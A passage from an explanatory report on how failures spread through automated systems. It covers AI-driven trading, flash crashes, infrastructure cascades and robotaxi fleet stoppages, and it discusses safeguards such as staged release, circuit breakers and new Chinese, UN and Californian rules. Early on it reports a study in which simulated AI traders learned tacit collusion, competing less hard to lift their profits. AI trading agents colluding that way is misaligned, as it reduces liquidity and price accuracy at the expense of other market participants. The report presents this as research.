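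The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that investment funds using AI to choose their holdings replaced them about once a month, compared with less than once a year for typical actively managed share funds. Many of the AI funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020. However, these funds are few and small, and frequent trading does not prove that they were all selling the same things.

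In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve Board used language models to repeat a simulated trading experiment originally designed for people. Each participant receives a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier participants did and then decides whether to trade. The models relied more on their own hints than people had and were less likely to follow the crowd, but they could still follow it when the instructions stressed maximizing profit.

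That result is reassuring about copying, but the experiment did not test the regulators' main concern. It gave each participant a different hint, whereas in a real market thousands of copies of one model could read the same headline and sell together without copying one another.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied another kind of similarity in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned by trial and error to compete less aggressively. This raised their profits, reduced liquidity and made prices less informative. The effect may be weaker in real markets, which have many more competitors who could profit by competing harder.

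## How often do such failures spread?

Small failures spread often and usually stop after a step or two, while failures that disrupt a whole market or city are rare. The evidence for this pattern is much stronger than the evidence for any exact rate. Markets have the best data, because exchanges record every trade. Records of power and telephone failures are useful but incomplete, and records for vehicles and homes mostly list only the cases that somebody reported.

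### Three ways to count one evening

A record of the San Francisco blackout could list one event, 1,593 robotaxi stoppages, or at least three robotaxis that got in the way of emergency crews. All three counts are correct, but they measure different kinds of spread. The stoppages were a common-cause failure, the path from the substation fire to the stopped cars was a cascade, and the ambulance delay affected people who were not using a robotaxi.

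Each kind of spread needs its own denominator:

| Kind of spread | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Same fault in many copies | Faults that appear in many machines, and the share of machines affected | Updates and other changes sent out |
| Cascade | Failures that make another system fail | All initial failures, including those that stopped at once |
| Harm to outsiders | People, trips or trades affected | Occasions when outsiders were exposed, such as ambulance journeys |

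A failure rate with the wrong denominator is misleading. Suppose a company sends 500 updates a year to a million devices, and one update disables 10,000 of them. The company needs to know that one update in 500 was bad to judge its release procedure. An owner would care more that 1% of devices failed that year. Dividing the 10,000 failures by the 500 updates gives 20 failures per update, although one update caused all of them.

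Definitions vary too. In *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) distinguish cascading failures from common-cause failures and add a third type, the escalating failure, in which one disruption makes an unrelated one worse. A phone outage that delays the repair of a burst water main would be an example. In *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, Klaver and Luiijf say that shared vulnerable software can trigger common-cause failures, but the definition they quote requires the failures to occur in the same area. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers worldwide, so those crashes would not strictly count as common-cause failures under that definition.

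### Price jumps in under 1.5 seconds

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very fast jumps. A jump counted if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 12 per trading day across the whole market. If the data covered 5,000 shares, the average share had about one jump every 400 trading days.

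Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, used the same definition and found 5,140 jumps in four months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. They deliberately picked months with very many jumps, so scaling their figure up to a year would be misleading. It would give 15,420 jumps, not far short of the total for all of 2006 to 2011.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied nearly the same definition to 100 frequently traded US shares and found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The choice of shares and months therefore changes the count enormously, even when the definition hardly changes:

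| Data | Jumps | Average per trading day |
|---|---|---|
| US shares, 2006 to 2011 | 18,520 | 12 |
| US shares, four turbulent months | 5,140 | 62 |
| 100 US shares, 2014 | 526 | 2 |
| 100 US shares, 2021 | 1,461 | 6 |

The last two rows have a clear denominator. On average, each of the 100 shares jumped once every 48 trading days in 2014 and once every 17 in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 jumps were in one share, American Airlines, on 28 January, during a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. Without those jumps, the 2021 rate is one every 25 trading days. This is still about twice the 2014 rate, but two years are not enough to establish a trend. The exact time limit matters little, since extending it to two seconds added only 11% to the count in 2014 and 7% in 2021.

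Most of these jumps are probably not spreading failures. Golub and colleagues traced 68% of the jumps they studied to a type of order called an intermarket sweep. US rules normally prevent an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader who uses a sweep takes over that duty by sending orders to match the best displayed price on every other exchange. The rest of the order can then trade immediately on one exchange, however bad the prices there become.

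Suppose two exchanges both show buyers at $20.00. Exchange B has buyers for another 30,000 shares at $19.99, while exchange A has very few below $20.00. A large sweep order sells to all the $20.00 buyers on both exchanges, then to lower bidders on exchange A, down to $19.80. The price there falls by 1% in a fraction of a second, although buyers on exchange B would have paid $19.99. The rule does not prevent this because it protects only the best price on each exchange. One seller causes the whole fall, and no other program has to react.

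Johnson and colleagues explain the jumps differently. They found that the pattern of jump sizes changes for falls shorter than about 0.65 seconds and rises shorter than about 0.95 seconds, which is roughly when people can no longer respond. They suggest that below these durations only programs set prices, and that simple programs crowd into the same few strategies. Their model reproduces the pattern, but they had no data on who traded. Golub and colleagues had more direct evidence because they could see how each order was marked, but more than a quarter of their jumps remained unclassified.

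Each explanation may hold for some jumps. Henrichs and colleagues found that buyers and sellers were usually far apart on price just before a jump, and they think it matters little whether a person or a program then places the order. They also found that most prices did not bounce back immediately, so many "mini flash crashes" lack the reversal that defines a flash crash.

Small jumps also seem to be a poor guide to large crashes. There were 2,919 jumps in October 2008, at the height of the banking crisis, compared with 491 in May 2010, the month of the US flash crash. Johnson and colleagues note that the ten shares with the most jumps were all in financial institutions, and compare the jumps to tiny cracks that precede the failure of an aircraft part. A simpler explanation is that bank shares were exceptionally volatile in 2008, so they would have had more jumps of every size.

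### Moves that last longer

Some researchers define an extreme price move relative to other moves instead of by a fixed size. The main example is *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018). According to Henrichs and colleagues, this approach selects the largest 0.1% of price changes over ten-second intervals. A US trading day of six and a half hours contains 2,340 such intervals, so a share will average about two extreme moves a day whether the period is calm or turbulent. Because the definition fixes the count in advance, the count cannot show how often markets malfunction.

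The study by Brogaard and colleagues can still help show who trades during extreme price moves. An earlier draft used Nasdaq trading data from 2008 and 2009, according to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*. Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders usually supplied liquidity when a single share moved, and they found little evidence that these traders caused extreme moves.

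Other studies reached a different conclusion. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency traders worsened extreme price moves measured over 1.5-second windows. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found that high-frequency traders used up liquidity during flash crashes even when the exchange was rewarding them for supplying it. The length of the window may explain part of the disagreement, because a firm that sells in the first second and buys back over the next nine would look harmful over 1.5 seconds but helpful over ten.

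Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, looked for price moves lasting several minutes. They start from the fact that random price movement grows with the square root of time, while a steady trend grows in proportion to time. Over a period 100 times shorter, a trend is therefore 100 times smaller, but the random movement is only 10 times smaller. In a few minutes of ordinary trading, the random movement should hide any trend.

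A "drift burst" is a short period in which the trend is nevertheless strong enough to stand out. Every five seconds, the researchers compared the direction of recent prices, mostly over the last five minutes, with their usual variation over a longer period. They applied this test to six US futures contracts, covering share prices, Treasury bonds, the euro, gold, crude oil and corn. The data ran from 2012 to 2017, with the share-index contract starting in 2010. The number of bursts depends on how high the test score has to be:

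| Minimum score | Drift bursts in all six contracts | Average gap for one contract |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5,010 | 2 trading days |
| 4.5 | 2,101 | 5 trading days |
| 5.0 | 933 | 10 trading days |
| 5.5 | 399 | 24 trading days |
| 6.0 | 167 | 58 trading days |

Raising the minimum score by 50% cuts the number of bursts by a factor of 30. The study's headline figure of one burst a week is consistent with a minimum of 4.5. Every row is valid, because chance alone would produce almost no bursts even at the lowest minimum. Which minimum to use depends on how strong a move has to be to deserve attention.

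The number of bursts also differs widely between contracts. At a minimum score of 4.5, crude oil had 667 and corn had 29, although the researchers examined fewer hours of corn trading each day.

Most bursts moved the price by between 0.25% and 2%, and only a handful by 3% to 8%. Christensen and colleagues regard most of them as small flash crashes, because the price changed direction afterwards in about 71% of cases. This is a generous use of the term, since any movement back within five minutes counted and the price typically recovered only about a fifth of its move.

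The number of bursts rose by 5% to 10% a year. In *V-shapes*, Flora and Renò (2022) looked for prices that drop and recover in a V shape, and also found an increase in recent years. Similar results from two different definitions make a real increase more likely.

One cause can also produce several entries in such a count. After the false report of explosions at the White House in April 2013, share-index futures, the euro and oil fell, gold and Treasury bonds rose, and corn barely moved. That one report could appear as five bursts in a count by market.

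### Trading halts and system failures

Halts look easier to count because the exchange announces each one. Since 2013, US exchanges have paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. These halts cluster heavily. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 in 471 shares and funds, so many of these were halted more than once. A halt also does not show whether news, thin trading or faulty software moved the price, and most jumps of 0.8% are too small to cause one.

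US exchanges must also report their system failures to the SEC. The agency keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders hear mainly about failures that visibly moved prices or led to a fine, such as the skipped auctions at the New York Stock Exchange in 2023. The number of public cases is therefore only a minimum count of failures.

### How far infrastructure failures travel

The best evidence on cascades comes from a database of disruptions in power, telecommunications, transport and other essential services. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, compiled it daily from news reports. By June 2009 it covered more than 4,500 serious events from around the world (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*).

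*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that cascades were not rare and that most stopped quickly. Experts had often described them as rare, potentially catastrophic and very hard to predict. The cascades also followed a small number of paths, mainly out of energy and telecommunications. *Methodology for the identification and probability assessment of cascading effects* (Klaver, van Buul and colleagues, 2014) reports that these two sectors started 85% of the commonly occurring cascades, which seldom went beyond two or three steps. Failures rarely came back to the sector where they began. The San Francisco fire did, when a stopped robotaxi held up firefighters.

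Cascades tend to be wide instead of long. In Rome in 2004, a broken pipe flooded a major telephone exchange. Water also stopped the backup generators from starting. Stergiopoulos and colleagues list six services that the failure affected directly:

- Fiumicino airport closed its check-in, ticketing and baggage services.
- A news agency had trouble sending data.
- Post offices had delays.
- Banks had delays too.
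- The city's power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network.
- Landline and mobile customers lost some of their connections.

All six were one step from the exchange. They had many customers of their own, but the failure apparently did not spread far beyond them.

Real events do not always fit one category. In July 2001, a freight train carrying acid derailed and caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore. According to Klaver and colleagues, the fire burst a water main and melted fibre-optic cables, while more than 1,200 buildings lost power. The water, data and power lines all ran through the tunnel, so this was a common-cause failure. The broken main then deprived the firefighters of water, which was a cascade. Two people recording this event in a database could easily classify it differently.

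### What share of failures spread?

The database can't be used to calculate the share of all failures that spread. It includes a power cut only if at least 10,000 customers lost their supply, and other events had to pass similar tests. Suppose a region has 10,000 power cuts and 1,000 are large enough to qualify. If 300 of those make another service fail and none of the small ones do, the share that spread will be 30% in the database but 3% in reality.

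Press reports can also miss real cascades. Klaver and colleagues give the example of a maintenance engineer who arrives late because the mobile network is down, a link that no newspaper would report. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) adds that researchers collect such data in different ways and that past failures may be a poor guide to new ones. For instance, *Identification of sources of failures and their propagation in critical infrastructures* (Rahman, Beznosov and Marti, 2009) drew on 12 years of public failure reports. Adding its cases to TNO's would be unsafe without checking for duplicates and different criteria.

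The number of steps also depends on how closely one looks. The smart beds that stopped responding in October 2025 were several steps away from the empty directory entry if one counts Amazon's internal systems separately, but a national database would probably list Amazon as one system and the beds as one step away.

TNO's findings also describe the 2000s, before so many companies rented their computing from a few cloud providers. A failure at one of those providers can now reach thousands of companies in a single step. Cascades may well affect more companies now than they did then, without passing through more steps.

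Short outages may partly explain why cascades stopped quickly. Klaver and colleagues describe an Italian study in which specialists estimated how badly their own sector would suffer if another failed for anywhere from less than an hour to 48 hours. The estimated dependence increased with the length of the outage. A brief power cut hardly affects a hospital with a generator, for example, but after a day or two the hospital needs more diesel, and the pumps at the fuel station may have no electricity.

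### Why most cascades stay small

In *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, Dobson describes a cascade as a series of failures that weaken the system and make further failures increasingly likely. A simple calculation shows how this can produce many small cascades and a few large ones.

Suppose each failure causes *m* others on average, and the actual number varies at random (technically, it follows a Poisson distribution). If *q* is the chance that a cascade reaches a given step, the chance that it reaches the next one is 1 − e^(−mq). The initial failure is certain, so *q* starts at 1. With *m* below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − *m*) failures, including the initial one:

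| Average failures caused by each failure (*m*) | Reaches step 1 | Reaches step 3 | Reaches step 5 | Average total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 13% | 4% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 31% | 20% | 10 |

In the first row, which looks most like TNO's findings, about a quarter of failures spread, but only one in 500 reaches the fifth step. In the last row, one in five does. If *m* rises above 1, a cascade can keep growing until little is left to fail.

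The same system can move between these rows. A power grid might have an *m* of 0.3 on a mild spring day and 0.9 during a heatwave, when its lines are already close to their limits. Its operators could understandably overestimate how robust the grid is after seeing hundreds of small failures stop early, because most of those failures happened on mild days. Failures also spread more easily in markets when buy orders are scarce.

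The calculation treats all failures alike, although a failed telephone exchange can affect six other services and a failed post office perhaps none. Nobody has published a reliable value of *m* for robotaxis or household devices.

### What vehicle and home records miss

US crash reports leave out incidents in which a vehicle blocks an ambulance or illegally passes a school bus. They also give little information about the spread of errors, because each report describes one vehicle. An investigator would have to compare many reports to find out whether the same software error caused the crashes. Many of the crashes have nothing to do with software errors, such as when another driver rear-ends a robotaxi.

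City records can include incidents that crash reports leave out. San Francisco's emergency department could say how often it had called Waymo and how long one employee had waited on hold. But such records are available only if a city keeps and releases them. They also cover only the incidents that staff noticed, and they do not count the emergency journeys that robotaxis did not affect. Recall filings give causes, but they are not a count of failures, because the number of events behind each filing varies.

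For household devices, one of the few public lists is the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit news reports. Its entry on the Eight Sleep beds shows how hard it is to count failures from such lists. It groups three reports under one incident, although nobody knows how many beds were affected. Its title calls the beds "AI-enabled", but the fault was in Amazon's ordinary code, so the incident doesn't belong in a count of AI failures. The database also leaves out many smart-home failures because they involved no AI, so a count of smart-home failures based on it would be too low.

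The underlying reports can be wrong or premature as well. Dexerto's *AWS crash causes $2,000 Smart Beds to overheat and get stuck upright* (2025), one of the three, reports Amazon's statement that normal operations had returned by about 6 a.m. New York time. Amazon later said the outage ended about 11 hours after that. Dexerto also notes that Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, had more than eight million reports by mid-morning. One person can report several services, and someone whose bed is too hot may report nothing, so this is not a count of people or devices affected.

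News reports also cannot show whether failures are becoming more common. If the number of stories about robotaxis doubles in a year, the cars may be failing more often, there may be more cars, or editors may have become more interested. The lists do establish a minimum number of failures. Between June and November 2025, Google, Amazon and Cloudflare each had an outage that disrupted many other companies. Robotaxis stopped in large numbers in at least two cities between December 2025 and March 2026. These events can't be used to calculate a yearly rate because there are too few of them and they were chosen for their size.

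### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered the best-known theory of why failures spread in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of a study of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow classified systems by two properties:

- **Interactive complexity:** parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see.
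- **Tight coupling:** one step follows another quickly, with little slack or time to intervene.

Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, several small failures that might be harmless alone will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. He thought most accidents have a simpler cause, such as one broken part with predictable effects.

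The theory also explains why better management might not be enough. Complex systems need people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, but tightly coupled ones leave no time to improvise, so staff must follow fixed procedures immediately. Perrow thought an organisation could not do both well. Adding backups does not necessarily help either, since each backup is another part that can interact with the rest.

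Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disputed this. They studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations with good safety records. On a carrier, strict hierarchy governs routine work, but when the pace rises, authority can pass to whoever knows most about the problem. This suggests that an organisation can combine discipline with improvisation. However, the researchers had chosen organisations that were already doing well. The political scientist Scott Sagan later examined near-accidents with US nuclear weapons and concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better.

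The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that complexity and coupling are hard to measure. Defenders of the theory can say that a supposedly dangerous system with no accidents in 30 years has not had one yet, and they can reclassify a supposedly simple system as complex after it fails badly. Hopkins also argued that ordinary management failings explain Three Mile Island itself quite well.

### Does the theory fit these failures?

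Some of the cases fit Perrow's theory closely. At Amazon, a delay in one copy of a program and a routine clean-up by another emptied the directory, though neither would have done so alone. The copies were backups for one another, which supports Perrow's warning about backups. Knight Capital's loss resulted from a combination of old code, a reused flag, a missed server, unread emails and an attempted fix that made things worse. It happened too fast for staff to understand what was happening.

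The infrastructure data fit Perrow's theory less well. If hidden interactions between sectors were the main danger, cascades should follow many surprising routes, but van Eeten and colleagues found a few familiar ones, such as a power cut stopping trains. This suggests that unexpected links between sectors cause fewer serious outages than the theory might lead one to expect. It does not refute Perrow, because a news report that gives "a power failure" as the cause omits whatever happened inside the power company.

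The market data contain both patterns. A sweep order that runs out of buyers on one exchange is a simple event with a predictable effect, and Golub and colleagues found thousands of them. The crash of May 2010 was much closer to a normal accident, because it involved a large sale, fast resales, withdrawn orders and a broken link between futures and shares.

Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of jumps lasting longer than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling of the size makes a jump rarer by about the same factor. These jumps have no typical size; small ones are common, and large ones are rare but always possible. The pattern broke down for faster jumps. It also describes single shares, so it cannot be used to predict how often a whole market will crash.

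Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, don't account for how many identical copies of a system exist. LockState disabled hundreds of door locks with one update meant for another model, although a lock that receives an occasional update is neither very complex nor tightly coupled and should be fairly safe by Perrow's standard. The locks failed together because they had all received the same wrong update, not because of a chain of surprising interactions.

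## Which safeguards stop an error from spreading?

An error spreads most easily when every machine receives it at once, or when each machine depends on the others to recover. Some of the protections described earlier address this directly, such as limits that block a broker's oversized orders and random delays that keep car chargers from starting together. Others, such as cameras that check a driver's attention, protect one car at a time. The safeguards below apply to whole fleets and markets, but each can fail or make the problem worse.

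### Staged release

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small share of its machines, watches them for a set time, and widens the release only if no fault appears. If a fault appears, the company returns those machines to the previous version, and the rest never run the faulty update.

How well a trial on part of a fleet protects the rest depends on how often the fault appears. Suppose 3,000 robotaxis drive 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's position in early 2026. A trial on 1% of them, or 30 cars, covers about 40,000 miles in a week. If a fault appears on average once per 100,000 miles, the expected number of appearances in that week is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Across the full fleet, the same fault would appear about 40 times a week.

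| Fault appears once per | Expected in a one-week 1% trial | Chance the trial shows it | Expected in a week across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 4 | 98% | 400 |
| 100,000 miles | 0.4 | 33% | 40 |
| 1 million miles | 0.04 | 4% | 4 |
| 10 million miles | 0.004 | 0.4% | 0.4 |

A small trial catches common faults but misses most rare ones. A second week on 10% of the cars adds 400,000 miles and raises the chance of seeing the once-per-100,000-mile fault to 99%. By then the fault would have occurred about four times, compared with about 40 times in a week on the whole fleet. The 1% trial alone would need 300,000 miles, or seven and a half weeks, to reach a 95% chance.

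Staff testing new driving software also have to recognise a fault when it appears. If the old software made the same mistake once per 200,000 miles, either version could easily have produced a single such mistake in the trial. Conditions matter as well as distance, since cars tested during the summer holidays would meet almost no stopped school buses.

Limited release helped contain a fault in Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in October 2021. The test version that caused false braking went to 11,704 cars, so the fault never reached the rest of the company's vehicles. The overall benefit of limited release is hard to measure because faults that companies stop in a trial rarely become public.

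The failures of gradual release are better documented than its successes. Google and Knight Capital both installed new code gradually, but nothing triggered the fault until after installation was complete. Google, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike released their programs gradually but then sent data to every machine at once. Cloudflare had a second outage, lasting about 25 minutes, on 5 December 2025 because it was not yet releasing all such changes gradually. Gradual release also slows repairs, as it did with Waymo's school-bus fix.

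### Running different software

A company could also avoid a common-cause failure by running different programs on different machines. Since the 1980s, Airbus has built aircraft that each carry flight computers with separately written software. If the programs failed independently, two of them would rarely fail together.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult and made mistakes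 in the same places.

Running different software on different systems reduces the faults they share but doesn't eliminate them. Learned models from two companies might also share faults if they were trained on similar data. Different software also costs far more to write and test, and nobody has shown that it would be worth the money for a robotaxi fleet. A cheaper compromise is to keep part of a fleet on the previous version for a while, which amounts to a slower staged release.

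### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker pauses trading so that falling prices stop triggering more selling and slower investors have time to notice a bargain. US markets have two kinds, and the exchanges run both as ordinary code.

The market-wide circuit breaker stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two thresholds apply only before 3:25 p.m. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall stopped trading on four days, and the index did not fall 13% on any of them.

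The single-stock breaker, called limit up-limit down, keeps each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% above or below that average. A share that has averaged $50 can trade between $47.50 and $52.50, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at either limit.

The Chicago futures exchange has its own trading pauses, such as the five-second one that may have helped end the crash of 6 May 2010.

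### 24 August 2015

The single-stock breaker added to the trouble on 24 August 2015. Chinese shares had fallen sharply overnight, US investors rushed to sell at the opening, and many shares in New York opened late. Most of that day's 1,278 trading halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade as a single share.

Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, because trading firms buy a cheap fund and sell the shares it holds. That morning the chain broke at several points:

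1. Some of a fund's shares had not opened or were in a halt, so firms could not tell what the fund was worth.
2. The firms could not sell those shares to protect themselves either, so they offered much less for the fund or stopped bidding.
3. Investors who had left standing orders to sell at any price found few buyers, and the fund fell far below the value of its holdings.
4. The fund itself then went into a halt, which removed one more price that firms used to value other funds.

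The iShares Core S&P 500 fund fell by 26% at its lowest point, while SPY fell by about 8%. News about the companies could not explain that gap, because both funds hold the same shares.

The breaker also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $95 per share, but its shares reopen after a halt at $72 with a 10% band. The price can rise only to $79.20 before trading pauses again. If the next two reopenings start from the previous limit, the price can reach $87.12 and then $95.83. It needs three steps to return to $95, and the pauses between them can take ten minutes or more. A reopening auction could in principle have set the price at $95 immediately, but exchanges limited how far an auction price could move.

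The halts did not start the fall, and thin trading would have hurt the funds even without them. The exchanges have since changed the reopening rules so that other venues wait for a share's listing exchange to reopen trading. That exchange now widens its auction limits in steps until buyers and sellers can agree on a price.

### Do halts calm trading?

Economists worry that the prospect of a trading halt can push prices towards the level that triggers it, which they call the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to stop after a 7% fall may sell after a 6% fall for fear of being unable to sell later.

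In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the breaker's first day of use, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rule the next day. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six and seven in the US, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once.

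*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the "magnet effect". In the model, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold for a trading halt, and the circuit breaker makes a fall of that size more likely. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examines pauses in individual Nasdaq shares. The pauses helped investors find a new price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and spreads were wider. A working group led by the exchanges found no significant magnet effect in the US halts of March 2020, although the exchanges were reviewing their own rule.

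These findings are compatible because a halt gives people time to think but also makes those who fear being trapped sell sooner. Which effect is larger probably depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how well trading reopens, so the details of a circuit breaker matter more than whether a market has one.

### Local fallback

Local fallback means that a machine can stay safe without the cloud or remote staff. The machine needs enough software, data and computing power of its own, and a way to detect a lost connection. Engineers often use a heartbeat for this, which is a short message that the server sends at regular intervals. If several heartbeats in a row don't arrive, the machine switches to its fallback.

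The right fallback depends on the product. A heated bed only needs to return to a neutral temperature, but a robotaxi has to drive out of traffic before it stops, which requires working sensors and an onboard map. Eight Sleep's Bluetooth update shows that a company can sometimes add a fallback after the sale.

A backup can break without anyone noticing because it is rarely used. Suppose one breaks once in ten years on average. If staff test it once a year, it will have been broken for about six months when they find out, so the chance that it is broken on any given day is roughly 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%. The test also has to resemble the real event, including complications such as the false voltage reading that kept Google's British generators off in October 2026.

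Local fallback can also cause problems when many machines use it at once. If 500 robotaxis lose their connection and 95% find a safe place to stop, 25 still block traffic lanes, and the other 475 need kerb space at the same time. Local fallback makes a fleet less dependent on its operator, but the operator still needs people to collect the cars.

### China's mandatory standard

China has finalized the draft standard it completed after the Wuhan outage. It published the standard as GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026, with effect from 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, but not automated parking.

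In Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026), Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explained the rule on stopping. A Level 4 vehicle that cannot continue should aim to stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, without relying on a driver inside. A Level 3 vehicle should aim for the roadside. Stopping in a lane of the Wuhan ring road would not meet either aim. But the rule does not guarantee that a vehicle will reach a safe place, and on an elevated road the nearest one may be far away.

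*从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批* (刘, 2026) reports that the June draft also said a Level 4 system should not depend on remote assistance to drive, and must keep doing all the driving itself while an assistant helps. TechNode notes that the published text also covers remote assistance. Such a rule would clearly apply to cars that stop when they lose their cloud connection. It would be harder to apply to Waymo's cars during San Francisco's blackout, which could cross junctions with unlit traffic signals on their own but sometimes waited for a person to confirm. An inspector would have to decide whether waiting for confirmation counts as depending on remote assistance.

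Before launching a model with L3 or L4 automated driving in China, a manufacturer must submit a safety file that describes the system, its risks and how the company controls them. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that the required safety management also covers over-the-air updates and that regulators can review it periodically. Third parties then test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on roads. Models already approved get longer to comply. The June draft gave them until July 2028, the thirteenth month after the start date, according to *自动驾驶新国标公示* (张冰, 2026).

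China also has rules for software updates and stopped cars. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules, lists a mandatory standard on software updates that has applied to new vehicle approval applications since 1 July 2026. Shanghai's measures for driverless tests and demonstrations, in force since 30 October, require companies to get staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with approval. Waymo has about 57 vehicles for each remote assistant on duty. The jobs differ because Waymo's assistants do not monitor particular cars, but Shanghai's ratio would leave far more people available if a whole fleet stopped.

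A draft revision of China's national traffic law would let authorities suspend an unsafe driving system and would make the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the system is active. The legislature published the draft in August 2026 and has not yet passed it. A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

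### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, monitor it after release and fit it with a safety data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Like China's standard, the rules rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell.

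AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes two legal forms of the rules. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 will recognise one another's approvals. A parallel Global Technical Regulation has no direct effect until a country writes it into its own law. The United States and China take part only in the Global Technical Regulation.

Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect in January 2027, the date The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives for the rules. The UN (2026) sent governments formal notice of the regulation on 30 July, and the underlying treaty gives them six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

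The rules are weakest on remote staff, whose role was central in San Francisco. In April, the British research group WMG pointed out that the draft mentioned remote functions 19 times but defined only one, remote termination (GlobalAutoRegs, *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). It asked for separate definitions of monitoring, assistance and intervention. In November, seven governments and blocs, including China, the United States and the European Union, proposed further work on the rules, with the last drafts due by January 2029. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (2026), which represents motoring clubs, called the rules a beginning and not "definitive validation" of the technology.

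### California and the US Congress

Since 1 July 2026, California has required operators of driverless cars to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. Police cannot give an ordinary traffic ticket to a car with no driver, so they can now give the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must report to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

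The 30-second rule deals with long waits on hold like the one during San Francisco's blackout, but an operator could answer every call on time and still leave a fire engine waiting for a car to be moved.

The rules the DMV adopted in 2026 require more data on incidents such as stopped vehicles and allow heavy driverless lorries in the state. They also let the department restrict a fleet's size, roads, speed or weather conditions instead of suspending the whole permit. Its freeway ban on Waymo in November was such a restriction, and it let Waymo keep serving city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest.

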